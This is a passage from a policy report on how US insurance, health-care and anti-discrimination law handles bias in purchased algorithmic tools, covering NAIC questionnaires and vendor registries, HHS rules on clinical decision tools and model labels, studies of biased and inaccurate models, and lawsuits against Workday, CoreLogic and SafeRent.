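It starts from a stricter position than the NAIC bulletin. An insurer should not use an AI system or external consumer data unless it can show that the resulting underwriting or pricing does not discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. It must also look for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs, and adopt one if it exists. These steps resemble the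 three steps of a US employment discrimination case, except that the insurer must complete them before anyone complains. The insurer can limit the assessment to groups whose membership it knows or can reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods.

Under the letter, an insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's claim that a product does not discriminate, or on a vendor's proprietary process, to conclude that it complies with the law. A one-page certificate of fairness is therefore not enough, but the insurer could add its own comparison of outcomes, as in Colorado's draft. To look for alternatives, our car insurer could ask the vendor for a version without the location records, or compare the score with a rival vendor's.

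New York takes the same approach to explanations. An insurer that refuses someone coverage or charges them more must disclose the information it relied on and its source. It may not use the proprietary status of a vendor's algorithm to justify a vague answer. Colorado's general AI act, by contrast, excuses some gaps in what a vendor has supplied. New York's position protects applicants better, but it gives the insurer no new right to obtain anything from the vendor.

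### What the NAIC's evaluation tool asks

The NAIC bulletin warned insurers to expect questions about AI, and in 2025 regulators began writing a standard set. They called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thinks regulators most want to "get smart about how insurers are using AI".

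Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The fifth version of the questions, from the end of August, has four parts.

| Part | What regulators ask the insurer | What it may need from a vendor |
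|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems and models it uses in each area, from marketing to claims, and of what type | Whether a purchased product contains a model, and what type |
| B | How it governs AI, including how it tests and monitors vendors' systems | Evidence of the vendor's own testing |
| C | For each high-risk model: name, version, vendor, limitations, date of the last test, how it tested for unfair discrimination, and whether it can modify the model | Version, limitations and test results |
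| D | Which of 25 categories of data each model uses, such as income, race or voice analysis, and who supplied them | A list of the data behind the model |

The questions go only to insurers. An insurer that cannot complete part D for a purchased score at least shows the regulator what information it lacks, and the regulator would see the same gap from every customer of that vendor. But the questionnaire asks only for a description of testing and does not require any particular test. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high-risk". It could rate the score as moderate and might then never have to complete part C, unless the regulator looked at the list of models that part A now requests and disagreed with the rating.

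Insurers had objected to the tool from the start. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked for a more targeted tool that protected confidentiality. It also suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), regulators refused because such algorithms still influence the people who decide. They were right to refuse, because the exclusion would have let an insurer avoid questions about our car score by having an employee approve each price.

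Trade groups also complained that the pilot was one-sided, had no fixed length and could lead to penalties for companies that took part (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Commissioner Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, who chairs the working group, replied in February that the scope was broad on purpose, so that the pilot could show what to narrow (NAIC minutes). The working group also added a sentence to clarify that the governance questions were not meant to create new requirements. It later surveyed the companies in the pilot and let insurers point to answers they had already given another state.

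These changes address much of the burden but not the fear of penalties. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, advised companies to treat a request to take part as an early examination. That was sensible advice, since some states did use the questions in real examinations.

The working group planned two more rounds of comments in the autumn and a vote on a final version at the NAIC's national meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) gave the date as 14–17 November, in Dallas. It is unclear whether members adopted the final version there. Even if they did, each state can still choose whether to use the questions.

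Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed firmer rules. Insurers there would have to keep testing AI systems used in underwriting and claims, and be able to halt unauthorised actions by those systems, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

### A registry for vendors

Under the NAIC's other project, regulators would question vendors directly. The project arose from concern that smaller insurers lack the market power to make vendors comply, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, according to minutes from NAIC (2025).

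That draft, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), covered pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of medical treatment. ACLI's *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), a February letter from the life insurers' association, argued that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the bulletin already gave guidance on vendors. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that by March the regulators were considering a narrower set of triggers for registration.

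The July version, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower. It covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover, and describes this as a first phase. Registration is voluntary. A vendor that registers would:

- describe its governance, its models and data, and their limitations
- list the insurers that have bought them
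- answer regulators' requests within set times, including requests for any results of bias tests
- report material changes to a model or dataset
- have a senior leader attest each year that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them

Life insurers got most of what they asked for, for now. But their argument that the bulletin was enough is weak, because the bulletin relies on contract terms that many insurers cannot obtain.

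The draft has a stronger provision for vendors that refuse to answer. When an insurer uses a vendor's model, the regulator may ask for the model in the insurer's filing or in a separate one from the vendor. If the vendor does not provide the requested information, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the model for property and casualty insurance in that state. Even an unregistered vendor therefore has a reason to cooperate, because it could lose that whole market rather than the business of one small insurer.

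A state's public records law might expose trade secrets in whatever vendors file. Under the draft, the NAIC will share material marked confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential. The draft also encourages states to protect vendors' secrets as they protect insurers', which would require a new statute in some states. Until those states pass one, their regulators may be unable to see the documents they most need.

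The annual attestation is harder to defend as written. Whether our car score discriminates unfairly in Colorado depends partly on the insurer's customers, their claims and how heavily the insurer weights the score, and the vendor may know none of this. The vendor could reasonably attest to its own tests and the accuracy of its documents, but a promise that its product is lawful everywhere is likely to be empty or very cautiously worded.

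Insurers would remain fully responsible under the draft. They would have to validate a model for their own customers, test and monitor it, and use contracts to secure access to the information they need. The law firm Alston & Bird says the registry is neither a licence nor a substitute for an insurer's own checks on its vendors. Vendors would give their bias test results to the regulator, but the draft does not require them to share the results with insurers.

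Comments on the July draft closed on 5 August, according to NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). The text was still a draft when the group met a week later, and states would then have to decide whether to use it.

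## US health care: bias duties for hospitals and the labels meant to support them

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two complementary rules. One requires hospitals, doctors and health insurers to look for discrimination in the tools that guide their decisions about patients. The other requires suppliers of electronic health record software to tell customers how developers built and tested predictive tools, including how they tested them for fairness. The NAIC's draft registry would collect vendors' bias tests for insurance regulators, whereas the second HHS rule provides them to the organisation that uses the tool. In October 2026 HHS repealed these information requirements, effective 28 December, but kept the duty to look for discrimination.

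### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule under that section covers anyone paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people (DLA Piper, 2024). That includes nearly every hospital.

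The rule has a section on *patient care decision support tools*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* defines these as any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decision-making, so a paper flowchart counts as well as an AI model. The section itself, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* sets out:

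- (a) A hospital or insurer must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- (b) It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- (c) For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban in part (a) has applied since July 2024 and the other two duties since 1 May 2025.

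Part (b) covers many clinical prediction models, because age is on its list of inputs and these models very often use age. Part (c) refers to the risk of discrimination in general. Read literally, it requires a hospital that identifies a tool because it uses age to consider also whether the tool treats racial groups differently. This matters because a model can disadvantage Black patients without using race as an input.

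All three duties fall on the organisation that uses the tool. Section 1557 does not normally cover a software company just because hospitals buy its products, so a hospital cannot use the section to demand a list of a model's inputs.

### What the labels contain

The second rule, known as HTI-1, was a way around that problem. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) is the part of HHS that runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. In 2021, 96 per cent of hospitals had certified software (ASTP/ONC, 2025), so a condition for certification affects almost the whole market.

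Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool, called *source attributes*. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), this information must be in plain language and available directly in the software or through a link. Officials often call it a "model card", and others compare it to the nutrition label on food. The table groups the attributes that matter most for discrimination.

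| Information on the label | How it helps a hospital look for discrimination |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool uses race, sex, age, or other demographic, social or health-status data | Identifies tools under section 92.210(b) |
| What the output is | Shows whether the tool predicts illness or something else, such as cost |
| Intended patients, and uses or patients the developer warns against | The hospital can compare them with its own patients |
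| Who was in the training data, and how representative they were | Shows which groups the developer had little data on |
| What the developer did to make the output fair and reduce bias | Gives the hospital something specific to ask about |
| Accuracy and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | Gives a first estimate of differences between groups |
| Accuracy and fairness in data from elsewhere, and who did the testing | Shows whether the results hold up in other hospitals |
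| How often the developer rechecks accuracy and fairness, and any results from local data | Helps with monitoring after updates |

Hospitals thus receive more information about fairness than Colorado's act or the EU's Article 13 guarantees to other deployers.

The labels still leave developers a lot of freedom. HTI-1 sets no minimum performance and does not specify how to measure fairness. If nobody has tested a tool on outside data, the developer can mark the items about that testing as unavailable, so a hospital can at least see that the test is missing.

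### Tools without a label

The requirement covers predictive tools that a record-software developer supplies as part of its certified product, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These can include models made by other companies. But hospitals and other companies also create and run their own models through certified software, according to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). If a hospital buys a model directly from a start-up and connects it to its record system, the record system must be able to store the model's source attributes, but the start-up does not have to supply them.

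Insurers' own software and specialist products outside the certification programme also need no label. Section 92.210 still covers these tools if a hospital or insurer uses them for clinical decisions, so a deployer may have to check for bias in the tools it knows least about.

Some software needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device, but many of the decision-support tools inside record systems do not.

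### Reasonable efforts when the vendor is silent

When HHS issued the section 1557 rule, it listed several things it may consider in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable:

- the hospital's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended, or customised it
- whether the developer gave it information about possible discrimination
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, which might include asking developers, reading medical journals and reviewing complaints

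A hospital whose vendor disclosed nothing has some excuse, but it cannot just wait for the vendor to volunteer information. If the hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected trait, or should know that the tool could discriminate, HHS expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer.

Suppose two large hospitals buy the same score for predicting which patients will return within 30 days, and the vendor keeps the inputs secret. The first hospital asks for the inputs in writing and is refused. It then searches the medical literature and compares the scores of Black and white patients with how many in each group returned. The second hospital only keeps the vendor's sales brochure on file. The first has probably made reasonable efforts under part (b) even though it does not know the inputs, while the second probably has not. A rural clinic that asked the vendor and searched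 the literature, but had nobody to analyse the scores, might also comply.

It is less clear what the first hospital should do next. Section 92.210 does not require it to stop using a tool that the vendor won't explain, whereas under Colorado's August draft rules a deployer that could not explain an adverse decision would be in breach. Part (a) also does not contain the words "reasonable efforts", so a hospital could in theory investigate diligently and still break the ban. HHS does not appear to have published a decision on a case like this.

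### A programme that measured need by cost

Two well-known studies, both published before the 2024 rules, give some idea of how much labels can reveal. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered the 3 per cent with the highest scores for its programme.

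At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The tool predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers calculated that if the tool had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of those above the cutoff would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

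A label like those under HTI-1 would have included the most important fact, that the tool predicted cost. A careful reader might then have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. But many readers might have seen nothing wrong, because predicting cost was common practice. The statement that the tool did not use race would have been true, but it would have given readers false reassurance.

A developer that tested for fairness by checking its predictions against actual costs could also have honestly reported no racial bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial gap only when they compared the patients' health.

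That comparison required the patients' scores, race and medical records, but not the model's formula. The hospital had all three and could have found the gap itself, with or without a label.

The developer's help made the tool easier to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. When the team changed the tool to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

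If the hospital used this tool today, section 92.210(b) would probably cover it because its inputs included age and sex. HTI-1 would require a label only if a record-software developer supplied the tool as part of a certified product.

### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

The second study tested a tool that HTI-1 clearly covers. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. It built the model with data on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

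As in the Upstart example, Epic's model can be tested on pairs, here one patient with sepsis and one without. According to Epic's own documents, the model ranked 76 to 83 per cent of such pairs correctly. Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

They also set an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended:

| | Hospital stays | Share |
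|---|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 | |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all stays |
| Stays in which the model would have raised an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |

Only 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. That is a reasonable point about the threshold, but the result for pairs of patients does not depend on the threshold.

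A label would have shown Michigan Medicine Epic's figures and the fact that the training data came from three other health systems. The item for outside tests might have shown that no independent results existed, which would have been a good reason for caution. The label could not have shown the 63 per cent figure, because nobody knew it until Wong and colleagues ran the model on Michigan's patients.

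The study measured accuracy and does not show that the model discriminated. But it suggests that hospitals should be careful with fairness results from elsewhere. If overall accuracy can fall this much in a new hospital, a model found to work equally well for Black and white patients in one hospital may not do so in another.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

Both studies therefore support local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to measure how common such testing was. In that survey, 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 79 per cent had models from their record-software supplier, the kind that HTI-1 would later cover. Sixty-one per cent had tested models for accuracy with data from their own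 health system, and 44 per cent had tested for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital systems or built models of their own. Poorer and independent hospitals, and those that only bought models, depend most on vendors' claims but were less likely to check them.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a government analysis, found that 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82 per cent reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent monitored it after introducing it. Predictive AI was more common in hospitals that belonged to larger systems (86 per cent) than in independent hospitals (37 per cent).

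The reported rise in bias testing from 44 to 74 per cent in a year is doubtful, because the two analyses may have differed in how they counted hospitals that test only some of their models. Both also rely on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated for bias" could mean anything from a full comparison of error rates to a quick look at average scores. The labels probably do not explain the increase, since they became compulsory only at the end of 2024.

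Besides lacking money, small hospitals may have too few patients to test a model for bias. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same rate of sepsis as Michigan Medicine would have about 140 cases a year. If a tenth of those patients were Black, it would have 14 cases with which to judge how well a model detects sepsis in Black patients. The detection rate would be 50 per cent if the model caught seven of them and 36 per cent if it caught five. A difference of two patients is too small to support a conclusion about bias. A small hospital needs results from a much larger group of patients, and the label is the only place where a developer has to provide them.

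### Why ONC removed the labels

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes as part of a wider deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. It argued that they had not been shown to be clinically useful and did not fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, after originally wanting to remove 34. But ONC kept its plan to drop the labels, so from 28 December, the effective date in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), developers will no longer have to provide the source attributes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026)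 reports that certification will also no longer require developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, or to keep the attributes and their risk practices up to date.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-care blog, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software suppliers, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the labels.

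A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool can use information about the demographic make-up of its training dataset, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for it. ONC could have dropped the requirement to display the information in the software and still made developers give it to the hospital.

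The cost argument is harder to assess. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not show what the labels cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. More choice would help a hospital whose vendor refuses to answer questions, but hospitals will find it harder to compare products on fairness if developers no longer have to publish comparable information.

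ONC's third reason has a weakness. The nondiscrimination rule, section 92.210, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts, and what they can reasonably do depends partly on what developers tell them. Without labels, hospitals will have less information and may not have to do as much to comply. Section 92.210 will therefore work less well alone than it did alongside the labelling rule.

### What remains of section 92.210

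HTI-5 does not change section 92.210, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. ONC relied on the nondiscrimination rule when it removed the labels in October. A federal court in Mississippi set aside the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination, but the duties concerning decision tools otherwise remain in force.

Enforcement is less certain. The April 2025 executive order against disparate impact also covers HHS, so the department is unlikely to pursue a hospital whose purchased model has an unintended racial effect. Patients can sue under section 1557 themselves, but they may struggle to bring a claim over unintended effects. The section uses the enforcement mechanisms of older civil rights laws, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue under one of those laws, Title VI,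 over unintended racial disparities. Colorado's general AI act adds little because it gives most health-care providers lighter duties.

### Getting the information by contract

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require new answers with each update. Large hospitals, like other large deployers, have the best chance of getting this information, especially from a developer that has already prepared the labels. It would be sensible for any hospital to save the existing labels before 28 December, though they will become less reliable as developers change their models.

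Some hospitals will also need help judging what they receive. In June 2026, months before ONC removed the labels, HHS officials said the health sector had asked the department for support in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

Hospitals can also record how often staff overrule a tool. Medicare's WISeR pilot suggests that this is worthwhile. The pilot uses AI vendors in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them,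 so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

The vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. A label in the HTI-1 format might not have disclosed this, because its funding item covers who paid to develop the tool. The approval figures also do not show whether the AI treated any group of patients worse. Medicare could check by breaking down the overturned decisions by race, sex, age and disability, and a hospital could do the same with the alerts its clinicians override.

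## Lawsuits against landlords, employers and their software suppliers

A vendor can refuse to tell customers how its product works, but in a lawsuit a US court can order it to hand over documents and data that no customer has seen. This happens during *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The surest way for a rejected applicant to get a vendor's evidence is to sue the vendor. Legislators wrote discrimination law mainly with employers and landlords in mind, so courts have had to decide when a software supplier is also liable.

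### When a vendor acts for the employer

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be such an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated advancing and rejecting candidates to its software. The ruling relied heavily on how much automation and decision-making authority the software allegedly had, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

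The court also gave an example of a supplier that would not be liable. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet would only be applying the employer's own criterion, so its maker would not be the employer's agent.

Many hiring tools fall somewhere between Mobley's description and the spreadsheet. Software that rejects every applicant without a driving licence, because the employer requires one, is close to the spreadsheet. Workday's Candidate Skills Match is further from it, because the software rates how well an applicant fits the posting the employer wrote. It extracts skills from the posting and the CV, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

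California law may give applicants a simpler claim against vendors. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act in Mobley's case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that an agent is directly liable under that act for its own conduct, so Workday could be liable even if its customers are not. Judge Lin also accepted that the act could protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

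California's regulations on automated systems in employment, in force since October 2025, support the same approach. Under them, a firm that performs a task employers traditionally do themselves, such as screening applicants, can be the employer's agent even if software does the work. Mondaq's *California Adopts New Rules Expanding the FEHA's Reach to AI Tool Developers* says this increases the risk of class actions for developers as well as employers. The court in the Workday case has not yet had to divide damages between vendor and customer. Colorado's new act divides them by relative fault.

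### Fifteen thousand applicants, many employers

Under the federal age discrimination statute, people can sue together in a *collective action* if they are "similarly situated" and each opts in. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify others aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. She applied a lenient standard, relying mainly on the allegations, because the only immediate consequence was that people would receive a notice.

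Workday argued that its customers shared no common policy, since each chose which features to use. Judge Lin rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage is a question common to all of them, she reasoned, however much weight a particular employer gave to the results. Applicants qualify if they meet three conditions:

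- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

Somebody with a "low" skills match could therefore join. The order left the parties to work out whether "good" counted as a recommendation.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people uninformed. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the law firms Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks. More than 15,000 applicants opted in.

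Proving the claim will be harder than bringing it. Under the order, statistics for the whole system can show a disparate impact even if there is none at some employers. But combined figures can mislead, as they can in New York City's pooled audits, so a convincing analysis would have to account for differences between employers and jobs.

Another difficulty is that a supplier may rely on other companies' AI. Mobley also complains about the Workday Assessment Connector, which he says uses assessments from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on computer games. Workday says the connector only links to other companies' AI. If that is true, pymetrics, which Mobley has not sued, may hold the most important evidence on this part of the claim.

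In November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

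These arguments are stronger now than in 2025, because the judge must look at evidence as well as allegations. The hearing on the proposed classes is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). An appeal could later undo part of the case, because Workday disputes that the age statute lets applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's running list of developments in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

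### The landlord or the screening company

Tenant-screening companies have argued, with mixed results, that their customers make the decisions. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked her building's manager, WinnResidential, to let her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, move in with her in Connecticut. WinnResidential refused because of a report from CrimSAFE, a criminal-records product sold by CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The employee on site could see only that CoreLogic had found a record. It took Arroyo eight months to learn that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn.

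Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that such refusals disproportionately affect Hispanic applicants. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with her that the act can apply to screening companies. But she had to show that CoreLogic directly caused the refusal, and the court found that the landlord, WinnResidential, had caused it. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to search, which employees could read the full record and whether to reject the applicant. CoreLogic had instructed it in the report to verify that the record was relevant.

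WinnResidential had told a state commission that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The court's conclusion is still persuasive, because CrimSAFE showed users the full record by default and WinnResidential had switched this off for its on-site staff. The company could easily have read the records, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases in which a landlord relies on a score that it cannot inspect.

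Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could be liable for a decision WinnResidential made without independent judgement. The court replied that WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies, because the policies were WinnResidential's own. A landlord that automatically followed a vendor's secret score would look more like a conduit. Even then, the vendor could point out that the landlord had chosen the cutoff, and the court's demand for a direct link would help the vendor.

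CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions now calls itself SafeRent Solutions, according to Cohen Milstein (2024), one of the law firms that sued it in a second case, *Louis v. SafeRent*. That case concerned the SafeRent Score, a product more like a typical AI scorer. The company's proprietary models calculate this three-digit number from an applicant's data. SafeRent compares the score with the landlord's criteria and reports "approved", "approved with conditions" or "declined".

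Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued in 2022 on behalf of people in Massachusetts who paid part of their rent with public housing vouchers. They alleged that the score discriminated against voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones, by relying on credit history and ignoring the voucher's value. In 2023 a federal court allowed their housing discrimination claims to continue, and the two sides settled before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including as much as $1.1 million for the tenants' lawyers. It also agreed to change its practices for five years:

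- Its model for affordable housing will not produce a score or a recommendation, only the underlying information.
- With its other models, it will not give a score unless the landlord certifies that the applicant does not hold a voucher.
- It can use a new score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, finds the score valid for them.

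The last term gives landlords a validated score, which most could hardly produce themselves because they have too few tenants with vouchers. Without a score, a landlord has to judge the applicant's records itself and can explain its reasons, though it may judge a poor credit history just as harshly. The agreement also lets SafeRent pass on ordinary credit scores if it names their source.

The judge called the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate" in the *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024), but no court decided whether the score discriminated. SafeRent admitted no fault and still believes its scores are lawful, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

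The cases suggest that a supplier is at greater risk when its software sets the criteria as well as applying them. The distinction is reasonable, but the courts have not settled it. The Second Circuit ruled after a full trial, while the early rulings against Workday and SafeRent assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The employment cases also rely on wording about agents that the Fair Housing Act claims did not use.

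### Treating a score as a consumer report

Plaintiffs in a 2026 lawsuit against the hiring vendor Eightfold argue that its scores of job applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a claim that does not depend on who made the hiring decision. If they are right, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could ask Eightfold for their files and dispute errors. Applicants would not have to prove discrimination, but they would not learn how the system treated other people.

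The statute covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold's position would be strongest if its software only processed what applicants had sent to the employer, and weaker if it added information from elsewhere. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the argument.

Even an accepted right to a file can be hard to use. CoreLogic was already subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act when Arroyo asked it for her son Mikhail's report. The company first demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail was too badly injured to grant, and later a certificate with a visible seal. Arroyo won $1,000 in statutory damages, plus punitive damages, over the first demand. The Second Circuit reversed the award because she had never supplied a valid certificate.

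### What Workday had to disclose

Discovery in the Workday case has produced less about the software than the applicants wanted.

| What the applicants requested | Result |
|---|---|
| A list of Workday's customers | Workday supplied it in October 2025 |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Workday may withhold them under attorney-client privilege |
| Customers' data on their applicants | Workday need not produce it, but the applicants can subpoena customers |
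| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Workday must produce them |

The last three results come from a May 2026 order, which Maatman and colleagues describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The workforce reports are relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. The reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one employer.

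The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. Raw applicant data is not privileged in itself, as Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains. The privilege protects the lawyers' choices about which data to test and how. Judge Lin left the ruling in place in June.

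This gives vendors a reason to keep bias tests within their legal departments. Sharing the results with customers could put the privilege at risk, so vendors might refuse to give employers the figures they need to monitor a purchased tool. Houston Harbaugh, which defends companies, advises them to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. A vendor that followed this advice could give customers one set of results and withhold a less favourable set.

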